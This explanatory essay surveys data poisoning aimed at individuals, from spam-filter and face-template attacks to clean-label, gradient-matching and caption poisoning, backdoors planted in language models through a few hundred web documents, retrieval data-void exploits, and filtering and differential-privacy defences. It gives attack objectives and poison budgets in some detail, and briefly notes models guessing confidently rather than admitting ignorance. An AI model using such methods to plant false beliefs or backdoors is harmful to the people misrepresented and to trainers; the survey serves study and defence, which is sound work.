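# Data poisoning aimed at individuals, and the limits of defending training data

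## What it means to poison a model against one person

Data poisoning changes what a machine-learning model does by changing the examples it learns from. Somebody adds or alters examples in the training data, and the trainer (whoever collects the data and trains the model) unknowingly builds the change in. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, dates the first known case to 2006. The early attacks aimed to make a model useless for everybody. A narrower kind concerns one person. For example, a face recognition system might confuse her with somebody else, or a chatbot might repeat a falsehood about her, while the system works as before for everyone else. People also use poisoning on themselves, in a practice called cloaking, by adding small changes to their own photographs or voice recordings before posting them so that models learn their faces or voices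 wrongly.

### How one person ends up in a model

Dora Venn, an invented example, is a physiotherapist in a small town. Her clinic's website shows her portrait with her name in the caption. A job site she has forgotten about still has an image of her old résumé. She once left a comment under a story in the local paper, and a handful of other pages mention her. She is not famous, but all of this can still end up in training data.

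Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, traced how images get into DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators started from snapshots of the web that the nonprofit Common Crawl had archived between 2014 and 2022. They extracted each image's address and the descriptive text that the page supplied with it, downloaded the images, filtered out sexual content, ran a face detector, and removed images that also appear in the tests used to score models. They then published only a table of the addresses and captions. Anyone who wants the dataset runs a script that downloads every image again, and gets whatever is at each address that day.

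The script blurs the faces it detects unless the user turns this off. Hong and colleagues estimate from a 0.1% sample that the detector misses at least 100 million faces in the whole collection, and that at least 136,000 of the images are résumés of real people with a public presence online. Dora's portrait could well go through unblurred, with her name attached.

Text takes a longer route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how likely a comment planted on a web page is to reach the training data of a language model. They simulated the planting on archived pages, so as not to litter live sites. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. When software converted those pages to plain text, 71.9% of the planted comments survived. Then came the filters: 28.8% of the pages passed a set of rules about length,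 repetition and blocked sites, 40.4% of the remainder passed a check for English, and 47.1% of what was left passed an automatic quality score, which makes about 5.5% for the filters together. Multiplying the stages gives

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of pages. Dora's comment is already on a page that takes comments, so the first factor drops out. Natural comments also got through the filters slightly more often than planted ones (7.2%), which gives hers roughly one chance in twenty once a crawler has fetched the page. None of these filters checks whether a comment is true.

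The surviving text goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large, mostly scraped collection. Post-training, a shorter stage on selected examples, then turns the model into a useful assistant. It can weaken the effect of poisoned text without removing it. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival in small models. After post-training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and under 15% in one with 709 million.

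Face recognition systems use Dora's pictures differently. They rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent inputs. Similar inputs get embeddings that are close together, so two photographs of Dora should get nearly the same list. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard set-up. A model g converts every scraped picture into an embedding, which the system stores with the person's name. Given a new photograph x, perhaps from a security camera, the system finds the stored picture x′ that minimizes the distance ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ and returns the name stored with x′. Poisoning this system against Dora means shifting her stored embeddings so that the embedding of a new photograph of her is closer to somebody else's than to her own.

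### The basic terms

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse overall, as when a recogniser starts mixing up everyone in its database. Targeted poisoning changes the output only for one chosen person, input or subject, so the recogniser might fail on Dora but still work for everyone else.

Targeted poisoning is easy for an attacker who also controls the labels. NIST points out that it takes only a few examples with the wrong label. If the attacker uploads several pictures of Dora under another woman's name, the model learns the other name. But a human checker who knew either woman would notice the error immediately, and in many systems the trainer does the labelling. Research has therefore concentrated on clean-label poison. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), following Shafahi and colleagues, defines this as poison whose examples "appear to be labeled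 correctly according to an expert observer". One example might be a portrait of Dora, correctly captioned "Dora Venn", whose pixels somebody has changed too slightly for the eye to notice but enough to move the embedding.

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present. *FoggySight* (2020) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues altered a small number of training photographs so that a face recogniser identified anyone wearing a specific pair of glasses as a chosen person. If that person were Dora, anyone could pass for her by putting on the glasses. Such an attacker normally has to control both the training data and the later input, since somebody must wear the glasses. With language models, the attacker hardly needs to control the input, because everyone who asks about Dora types her name. A targeted poison against a named person therefore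 differs little from a backdoor. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) includes in its catalogue attackers who pick out every training text containing a specific name, and attackers who change nothing when the model is used.

Poisoners seldom get to see the model they hope to affect, so they work on a surrogate, a known model that stands in for it, and hope that the effect carries over. For example, a poisoner might adjust Dora's portrait until a freely available recogniser misidentifies it, trusting that a company's private system will do the same. Fawkes, a face-cloaking tool released in 2020, works this way.

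The poison budget is how much of the training data the poisoner controls, either as a number of examples or as a share, written η. Twenty altered portraits in a collection of 12.8 billion images give an η of only about 0.0000000016, but if they are the only pictures of Dora in the collection, the poisoner controls everything a model can learn about her face. The share can be misleading for language models too, since Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the model or its dataset.

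### Three causes of the same false answer

Suppose a prospective patient asks a chatbot about Dora, and it falsely answers that she lost her licence in 2021. The patient can't tell where the claim came from, and there are at least three quite different possibilities.

A model that repeats an accusation against a person may have been poisoned. If so, someone posted the accusation on enough web pages that some got through the crawl and the filters, and the model learned it in training. The claim will stay in the model until the trainer retrains or corrects it, even if all the pages disappear.

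Or the chatbot may have looked it up. Many chatbots search the web while answering, which is called retrieval, and a misleading page can then change the answer without changing the model. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) built 56 test cases around data voids, which are subjects with little or no reliable material, and published one page for each. Across three web-searching systems (ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro), their page turned up in 31% of the answers, and in 42% when it was on a site that search engines could find easily. Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited the page carried a warning. A small-town physiotherapist's name is already close to a data void, so somebody who wants to smear Dora may find it much easier to publish one well-placed page than to poison a model. The effect is also easier to undo, because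 it should end once the page drops out of the search results.

The third possibility is that nobody did anything. Language models make up plausible details, as one would expect with obscure people. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. One model, asked three times for his birthday, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in autumn.

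Kalai and colleagues explain why a model can produce false statements even when its training data is accurate. They show that generating true statements is at least as hard as sorting them from plausible false ones, and that a model's rate of false output is, roughly, at least twice its error rate on the sorting task. Sorting is easy for spelling because there are rules to learn, but birthdays follow no rule, and every correct date has 364 equally plausible wrong ones. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if all the text is true. Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to judge models give no credit for that answer, and so reward guessing.

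An outsider can partly tell these causes apart. If the accusation against Dora disappears when web search is off, a retrieved page probably caused it. If the accusation remains, the outsider can repeat the question several times. Invented details tend to change between answers, as Kalai's birthday did, while a planted claim should stay the same. This is a rule of thumb at best, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess, and an honest mistake that many websites have copied will look just like a planted claim. Searching the training data would be a far better test, but Hong and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose it.

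An audit of Russian disinformation shows how hard the distinction is to draw in practice. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions based on known false claims and collected 416 answers. Thirty-four of the answers (8%) linked to the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked sites. Almost all of these links appeared in answers to narrow questions that mainstream media had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was a shortage of good sources, because successful poisoning should have affected answers to every kind of question. That reasoning may be right for a broad propaganda campaign, but it does not apply to targeted poisoning, which is designed to affect only narrow questions. The links themselves are probably better evidence of retrieval, because a chatbot can repeat something from its training data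 without linking to anything.

### Who is doing it to whom

So far Dora has mostly been the victim. A stranger with a grudge might post subtly altered pictures of her, or a series of false comments. The trainer is then a victim too, having paid to build a model with a defect that somebody else chose.

Suppose a company scrapes the web without permission to sell a service that identifies people from snapshots. Dora hears about it and runs her portraits through a cloaking tool before the clinic posts them. Like the stranger, she makes small changes to correctly labelled pictures, designs them on a surrogate model, and hopes their effect survives training. But here the trainer is the intruder, and the error she causes in the model protects her privacy.

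Research on face recognition uses the same terms for cloaking one's own photographs and for planting data to harm someone else. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow this custom and call the person who cloaks her photographs the "attacker" and the trainer the "defender", but they note that this is odd, because the trainer is the one who means to breach her privacy. From here on, "attacker" means only somebody who plants data to harm or misrepresent another person, so Dora is not an attacker when she cloaks her own photographs.

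A training method that resists small changes to pictures will resist them whoever made them, so better protection for Dora against the stranger will quite likely also make her own cloak less effective.

### Why average accuracy cannot reveal it

Trainers normally judge a model by its average score on test examples they kept out of training. This works fairly well against indiscriminate poisoning. NIST notes that such attacks cause a large drop in the standard measures and that monitoring usually reveals them.

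A model's overall accuracy won't reveal that it has been poisoned against one person. Suppose a recogniser covers a million people and the trainer tests it with one new photograph of each. It gets 990,000 right, a score of 99%. If somebody then poisons it against Dora, it gets 989,999 right and scores 98.9999%. Repeating the test with a different million photographs would typically shift the score by about 0.01 percentage points, a hundred times as much as the loss of Dora. A more realistic test on 10,000 people would have a one in a hundred chance of including her.

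Standard tests can miss poisoning much broader than this. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. According to Babatunde Carew's summary, inaccurate answers became about 5% more likely, yet the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

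A trainer who tested the system on Dora might see the failure at once, but would need some reason to pick her out of the million. The test could still miss the failure if its photographs came from the same scrape as the training pictures and Dora had cloaked them all. The system would then be comparing cloaked pictures with cloaked pictures, and might well get every one right. The error would appear only with an unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera.

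## The first attacks on a single victim, 2006 to 2022

Researchers described attacks on a single person before anyone had tried one. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on learning systems partly on a continuous scale from targeted to indiscriminate. Their table includes an attacker who alters the training data until the system is "unusable for one person or service".

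Their worked example was a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. In its simplest form it averages the normal traffic it has seen, draws a sphere around that average, and raises an alarm about anything outside. It then retrains on whatever it let through. An attacker who wants one particular intrusion to pass can send traffic that lies just inside the sphere, on the side nearest the intrusion. The average moves slightly, the sphere moves with it, and the attacker repeats this until the sphere covers the intrusion. Barreno and colleagues calculated that if N normal examples support the sphere at the start, and only the attacker adds more, then moving it by D times its radius takes at least

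N(e^D − 1)

attack examples. With 100 normal examples, that is 172 for a shift of one radius and about 1,900 for three.

They also noticed that a targeted attack depends on exactly where the boundary lies, and suggested placing it partly at random. They called their ideas on defence speculative, and they had worked out the attack only by calculation.

### Blocking one email

Two years later, much the same group attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues describe a "focused" attack, which makes the filter block a specific email that the victim has not yet received.

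Suppose Dora Venn bids by email for a contract to treat a hospital's staff, and a rival wants to stop the hospital from seeing her bid. The rival sends the hospital junk emails containing her name, her clinic's name and phrases that a bid is likely to use. Every week, the hospital retrains its spam filter on the mail it has received. The rival's emails are correctly labeled as spam, but the filter learns to treat their words as signs of spam, and Dora's bid contains many of those words.

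SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate email) and 1 (typical of spam). Leaving out an adjustment for rare words, the score is

s / (s + h),

where s is the share of spam emails that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate emails that do. Say the hospital has 2,500 emails of each kind, and "Venn" appears in 40 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Its score is 0. If the rival sends 100 emails containing the name, s becomes 100/2,600, or 3.8%, while h stays at 1.6%, and the score jumps to about 0.7. The filter then combines the scores of the most telling words in an email and labels it legitimate, spam or "unsure".

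The attacker has to guess what the coming email will say, but does not have to see the inbox or forge headers. The filter scores each word independently, so a partial guess still helps. Nelson and colleagues tested this on an inbox of 5,000 real emails, half of them spam, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. When the attacker sent 300 emails and guessed 30% of the target's words, the filter changed its label for 60% of the targets. With 100 emails and a 50% chance of guessing each word, it mislabelled 32%. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. These are rough figures from a small sample, and some of the targets were labelled "unsure" rather than spam, so a careful user might still have found them. The paper also gives the 300 emails as 16% of the training set, although they are 6% of 5,000.

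Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that trains the filter with and without each new email and rejects the email if it makes the results worse. It caught every email in a cruder attack, which put whole dictionaries into spam to make the filter useless for everyone. It could not tell the focused emails from ordinary spam, because the only email they harm has not arrived yet. When the paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list that April, Justin Mason suggested adopting the defence anyway against "the less targeted form of the issue". Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, replied that he thought he was already doing something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand, but neither man had a defence against the targeted form.

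### Moving a stored face

Some face recognition systems also retrain on whatever they accept. People's faces change as they age or grow beards, so a system that compares Dora with a picture from years ago will start rejecting her. One remedy is to update the template, the stored record of her face, each time the system matches her with high confidence.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems* (2012), attacked a simple system of this kind. It turned each face into a short list of numbers and stored the average of n pictures as the client's template c. When a new picture x was close enough to the template, the system updated it to

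c′ = c + (x − c)/n.

To pass as Dora, an attacker stands at the camera, claims to be her, and holds up a printout of her face altered slightly towards the attacker's own, but not so much that the system rejects it. Each accepted printout shifts Dora's template a little towards the attacker's face, so the next one can go further. After enough rounds, the template matches the attacker's face, and the attacker no longer needs the printouts.

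In a system that gives every new picture the same weight, each printout moves the template by d/n, where d is the largest distance at which the system still updates. The attacker therefore needs nD/d printouts to cover the distance D between the two faces. If the system instead weights all past pictures equally, each new one moves the template less than the last, and the attacker needs at least n(e^(D/d) − 1) printouts, which is Barreno and colleagues' formula again. With n = 10 and faces 2d apart, the attacker needs 20 printouts in the first case and 64 in the second. The first system adapts better to an ageing client but is also easier to poison.

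The experiment used 40 people and all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. With equal weights, most attacks were complete after 10 to 20 printouts, but the attacker could benefit much earlier. At the start, a typical impostor had about a 1% chance of acceptance. After five printouts, the chance rose to between 10% and 20%, while the system rejected victims hardly more often than before. After ten, the chance was close to 50% for most victims, and the system was also rejecting many of the victims themselves.

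This first study assumed an attacker who knew everything about the system, including the stored template. In *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates*, Biggio, Didaci and colleagues (2013) relaxed this assumption and found that the attack also worked with several templates per client and with other ways of comparing faces. In *Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack*, Roli, Biggio and Fumera (2013) describe a version in which the attacker has only a similar enough photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network, and report that this attack needed more printouts but still succeeded.

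Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic found a flaw in this scenario in *Biometric Backdoors* (2020). If the camera can't tell a printed face from a real one, the attacker could hold up a photograph of Dora every time, without any poisoning. They therefore limited the attacker to changes a person could make physically in front of the sensor, and tested modern recognisers based on deep neural networks. With one photograph of the victim and knowledge of the network, the attacker succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts. When the attacker had to work on a surrogate model, success fell to around 15%. The threat was still real, but much smaller for an outsider than the early results suggested. It matters in practice because, as Lovisotto and colleagues point out, Apple's Face ID updates its templates automatically.

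They also found that the attack could be detected by checking whether successive updates keep moving the template in the same direction, since genuine pictures of Dora vary in all directions. This check detected over 99% of attacks after two pictures. Its equal error rate, the rate at the setting where misses and false alarms are equally common, was between 7% and 14%.

### A backdoor for one chosen identity

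Template poisoning requires repeated visits to the camera, but an attacker with access to the training data can poison it before the model is trained, as in the experiment with the glasses. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a face recogniser on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. In their simplest attack, the attacker took one photograph of a face, made five copies with faint random noise, and labelled them with the name of the person to impersonate. In all ten repetitions, the trained model identified that photograph, and new noisy copies of it, as the chosen person. The poisoned models' accuracy on ordinary pictures was between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model.

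Here too, the poison's share of the whole dataset (five pictures in 600,000) is misleading. The average person had about 470 pictures, and the trainer drew 90 of each person's pictures for every pass through the data. For an average target, roughly one in every 90 pictures labeled with the target's name would be poison.

The five copies opened the backdoor only for one photograph and near-copies of it. To let in anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses, Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses onto pictures of various people and labeled them all with the target's name. With 57 such pictures, the attack worked about 90% of the time, and other glasses did not trigger it. To make the pasted glasses harder to notice, an attacker could make them nearly transparent in the training pictures, then wear the real glasses later. With large purple sunglasses, 57 pictures were still enough, but with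 black reading frames the success rate was only 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suggest the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

They then tried the attack with real glasses on five friends, photographing each from five angles. The poison now had to include real photographs as well as edited ones. With sunglasses, two of the friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned examples, but the attack was still not fully reliable for the other three after 200. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) studied physical backdoors further, using a purpose-built set of photographs of people wearing everyday objects.

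In both studies, the attacker controlled the labels. Chen and colleagues envisioned an insider on the team that collects the data. A stranger who can only post pictures online often cannot control the labels.

### Poison that carries the right label

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues devised feature collision, a method for making clean-label poison, in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018).

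Say the attacker wants a recogniser to mistake a photograph of Dora for her colleague Alice. The attacker starts from a harmless picture b of Alice and looks for a new picture p that minimizes

‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

Here t is the photograph of Dora and f(t) is its embedding. The first term is small when the new picture's embedding is close to Dora's. The second is small when the new picture's pixels are close to those of the original picture of Alice, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The computation changes the pixels to bring the embedding nearer to Dora's, then moves them back towards the original picture, and repeats these two steps up to thousands of times.

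A human checker sees Alice in the picture and correctly labels it "Alice", but the model represents the picture almost exactly as it represents Dora. Training on that label shifts the model's boundary between the two names so that the poisoned picture falls on Alice's side, and the real photograph of Dora ends up there too, without anyone having to alter it.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested this on a network that someone else had already trained. The trainer kept its embeddings fixed and trained only the last layer, to tell dogs from fish. Companies often train this way when they have little data of their own. A single poisoned picture was enough in all 1,099 attempts, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. However, the conditions were very favourable to the attack, because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801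 training pictures, so it could fit every picture exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that perfect success is not generally possible.

When the trainer retrained the whole network, a single poison no longer worked. The collision exploits flaws in how the early layers process a picture, and retraining corrected those flaws, so the poisoned picture's embedding moved back among those of its own kind. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target (30% opacity) into each poison and made 50 poisons from different pictures. About 60% of their attempts to make the network classify a bird as a dog then succeeded. The attack worked more often on unusual targets, with a success rate of 70% for airplanes that the model already had trouble recognising, against 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. If the same holds for faces, a person whose pictures look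 unlike most of the training data would be at greater risk.

Shafahi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who wants a system to mistake Bob for Alice could add Bob to group photographs of Alice. But in their experiments they targeted one particular image at a time, which the attacker had to have beforehand. A camera at a door takes a new picture of Dora every time. The attack could still work if her pictures all have similar embeddings, as they should in a good recogniser, but Shafahi and colleagues did not test this in their experiments with dogs, fish and birds.

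The attacker also needs to know the model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker has the trainer's own network. Other networks compute different embeddings, so a picture that collides with Dora's in one may be far from it in another. The paper's remedy was to surround the target with several poisons instead of placing one on top of it, so that the target would be more likely to stay among them in an unfamiliar network. Poisons of either kind still sit among examples with a different label, and *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) built a filter based on this.

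### Gradient matching

Feature collision depends on embeddings that barely change during training. A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it initially has no useful embeddings to collide with. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by targeting the training process itself.

A network learns in small steps. At each step, the training software measures the model's error on some examples, called the loss, and computes the gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to reduce that loss. If an attacker could insert the photograph of Dora with the label "Alice", its gradient would push the parameters towards the mistake the attacker wants. But a human checker would catch the wrong label, so the attacker slightly changes the pixels in correctly labelled pictures of Alice until training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction.

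If g_t is the gradient from Dora's photograph with the false label, and g_p is the combined gradient from the altered pictures of Alice with their true label, the attacker minimizes

1 − (g_t · g_p) / (‖g_t‖ ‖g_p‖).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the whole expression is zero when they point in the same direction. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the size of the gradients varies too much during training. They compute both gradients on a single clean model that the attacker has trained or downloaded. They also shift, crop and flip the pictures at random while making the changes, since a trainer will probably do the same.

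This explains why the poison can survive training from scratch. In feature collision, the better the network learned what the poisoned picture really showed, the less the attack worked. With gradient matching, learning to recognise the altered pictures correctly moves the parameters in every layer in the attacker's direction. Geiping and colleagues prove that ordinary training on the poisoned data also reduces the attacker's loss if the steps are small enough and the two directions stay roughly aligned. They can't guarantee that the directions will stay aligned, because the attacker matches them on one finished model, while the trainer's model passes through many different states. The evidence that the attack works in practice comes from experiments.

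Gradient matching worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Altering 0.1% of the training pictures, by less than 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, reliably made a newly trained network misclassify the chosen image. It was the first such success on a dataset of that size. An earlier method, MetaPoison, had worked against networks trained from scratch only when the pictures were small, and it needed computation equal to 8,893 passes through the training data, compared with about one for gradient matching.

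The 0.1% is about as many pictures as one whole category contains, since ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. The method takes all its poisons from a single category, so an attacker who used it on faces might have to alter nearly every picture of Alice. That seems realistic mainly if Alice is the attacker or is helping. But none of the altered pictures has to show Dora, so a trainer who suspected foul play and inspected every picture of her would find nothing wrong.

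### How well the attacks held up

By 2020 many such attacks had impressive success rates, but each team had tested its own under different conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) rebuilt several of the original experiments, ran each 100 times with randomly chosen targets, and then changed one condition at a time.

Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time in its original set-up, but 51% of the time when the trainer randomly cropped and flipped the training pictures, which is standard practice. The success rate of the version that surrounds the target fell from 88% to 19%. For a backdoor attack with a hidden trigger, the rate fell from 69% to as low as 18% when the victim used a common modern network instead of an older one. Some of the supposedly clean-label pictures were also visibly damaged. In one example, feature collision had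 made a cat so unrecognisable that a human checker would probably not have labelled it "cat". When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the changes to 8 brightness levels, every attack they tested became less effective.

They also criticised the usual practice of stating a poison budget as a percentage of the training data. The same percentage gave very different success rates in small and large datasets, so percentages from different papers are not comparable.

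Feature collision showed that a correctly labelled picture can do harm, but its high success rates came under conditions that few real trainers would reproduce. Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching on the benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues had built, using small pictures from a collection called CIFAR-10, and it clearly outperformed the other attacks. It had the advantage of coming later, and its design already included random cropping and flipping.

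### When the caption is the label

The work on clean labels assumed that somebody checks the labels. That became less realistic from 2021, because a new kind of model learned from pictures and captions taken directly from the web. The captions serve as labels, and whoever posts a picture writes its caption. The best-known model of this kind, OpenAI's CLIP, has one network for images and another for text, trained so that each picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. CLIP classifies a new picture by finding the description with the closest embedding.

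Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of this type on two scraped datasets, one with 3 million captioned images and one with 15 million. They could go back to the simplest poison, the target picture with the wrong caption. A few such pictures among millions made the model misclassify the target. None of the poisoned models scored significantly lower on the standard test. For someone like Dora, this is more worrying than feature collision, because the attacker needs no mathematics or knowledge of the model, only a few web pages that the scraper will visit. As before, though, the demonstration covered one exact picture, not every picture of a person.

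Later studies of backdoors in CLIP confirmed that the model is vulnerable, but under assumptions more generous to the attacker. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses things already in the pictures as triggers instead of adding one, and assumes that the attacker runs the whole training. To test a defence, *CleanCLIP* (2023) altered 1,500 images in a 3-million-image dataset and, in most of its attacks, replaced their captions too. The backdoor was meant to work on any image with the trigger, and it took 0.05% of the data, far more than a few pictures. The study needed a clean dataset to start from, and assumed that nobody had poisoned the copy it downloaded in January 2022, although it noted that poisoning a dataset of this kind is practical.

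## Filtering, robust training and later removal, 2018 to 2026

A trainer can defend against poison before training by filtering the data, during training by limiting how much a few examples can change the model, or after training by trying to remove the effect from the finished model. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) sort defences this way in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. They point out that targeted poison causes no general loss of accuracy that the trainer could measure and correct, so the trainer has to choose a defence blindly.

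### Looking for outliers

Filters assume that poison differs measurably from genuine data. Say a recogniser has 100 pictures labelled "Dora Venn", and five of them really show other people in the purple sunglasses from Chen and colleagues' experiment. A trainer could look for them with spectral signatures, a method from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The trainer first trains a network on everything, poison included. Then, for each name separately, the trainer computes the embedding R(x) of every picture, subtracts the average embedding R̄ for that name, and finds the direction v in which the embeddings vary most. Each picture gets the score

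((R(x) − R̄) · v)²,

which is large if the picture lies far from the average along that direction. The trainer deletes the highest-scoring pictures and trains a new network from scratch.

The method relies on what the network has learned from the poison. Sunglasses were a reliable sign of the label "Dora Venn", so the embeddings represent sunglasses strongly, and the five poisoned pictures form a clump some distance from the genuine ones. That distance adds to the variance along the line between the two groups, so v tends to point along that line. The same calculation failed when Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels, because ordinary pictures vary too much.

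They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label. In each run they added 250 or 500 mislabelled images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel. In 14 of the 16 runs in their main results, ten or fewer poisoned images survived the filter. In the worst run 57 of 250 survived, but retraining still removed most of the backdoor. The mark then produced the attacker's label on 2.0% of test images, compared with 74.2% before and 1.2% for a network trained without the poison.

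Tran and colleagues also prove that the two groups are separable if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poison's share of the examples with that label and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If 5% of the pictures are poison, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and if 1% are, about 24σ. The constant 6 is somewhat arbitrary, but the formula shows that the guarantee is weakest when the attacker needs only a few examples. It also requires ε to be below one half. If somebody has altered every picture of Dora, there are no genuine ones for the poison to stand out from.

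The trainer also has to guess how many images are poisoned. Tran and colleagues delete one and a half times the presumed number from every label, since they don't know which label the attacker chose. With 250 presumed poisons and ten labels, that means deleting 3,750 images, at least 3,500 of them harmless.

Another filter, activation clustering, groups the training examples by the activity they produce inside the network, so pictures of other women under Dora's name should form a group of their own. Nearest-neighbour filtering, which suits feature collision, compares each example's label with the labels of the examples closest to it. But it may discard genuine pictures of people who have only a few. If Dora has three pictures and the filter checks the five nearest neighbours of each, at least three of those neighbours must show somebody else.

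All these filters have trouble with poison that lies close to clean data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures on correctly labelled poison of this kind. The test favoured the filter, which was given the category containing the poison and allowed to flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. The filter found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of categories, and about half in its best case.

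An attacker who knows about the filters can design poison to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed three attacks that got past five common filters, including filters based on nearest neighbours and on directions of variance. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, had failed against the same five. With 3% poison, the new attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The attacks were indiscriminate, were tested on simple linear models and assumed that the attacker knew the clean training data, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a stranger could get past a filter to reach Dora. But Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker can design poison that scores low on whatever measure of oddity a filter uses.

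Filters remain useful against attackers who don't try to evade them, and researchers still refine them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies Tran and colleagues' method to models that work on program code.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Robust training does not require the trainer to identify the poisoned examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) observed that the gradients from poisoned examples tend to be larger than those from clean ones and to point in different directions. They therefore tried differentially private training, a technique meant to stop a model from revealing whose data it learned from.

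In ordinary training, the software averages the gradients of a batch of examples and changes the model accordingly. In differentially private training, it first shortens ("clips") each example's gradient g to a maximum length C:

g′ = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

The training algorithm then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise, and updates the model. A single picture, however strange, cannot contribute more than the clipping limit C to the sum, and the noise hides small contributions. The defence assumes that the attacker has few examples, since a hundred poisoned examples can together contribute up to 100C.

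In experiments by Hong and colleagues, differentially private training prevented the intended misclassification when the attacker had a single clean-label poison. When the attacker could add more, the defence only raised the number needed. It also halved the damage from randomly flipped labels, but did little against a very strong indiscriminate attack that the researchers considered unrealistic. The settings were often too loose to give any meaningful privacy, so protection against poison may not require settings as strict as privacy does. But the models were fairly small, and an attacker can adapt by clipping gradients and adding noise in the same way while designing the poison.

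The main drawback of differentially private training is lost accuracy, and the loss can be very uneven. In one experiment in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on the well-represented classes and by 68 on the underrepresented one. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to classify faces by gender and found that differentially private training widened an existing accuracy gap between white and black faces.

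Clipping and noise both make it harder for a model to learn the faces of people with few examples. Once a model has learned the common faces, it makes its largest errors on the rare ones, so their gradients are the longest and clipping shortens them the most. Suppose a pass through the data takes 1,000 steps, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of C in every direction. Much of the noise cancels out, leaving about √1000 × C, or 32C, in any one direction. During that pass, a celebrity with 500 pictures can push the model by up to 500C, but Dora, with five, can push it by at most 5C. Her pictures' combined push would take about 40 passes to match the accumulated noise.

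Clipping and noise defend against five poisoned pictures by limiting their influence on the recogniser, but they limit the influence of Dora's own pictures in the same way. A trainer who increases the clipping and noise to protect her from an attacker with five pictures may end up with a recogniser that never learns her face.

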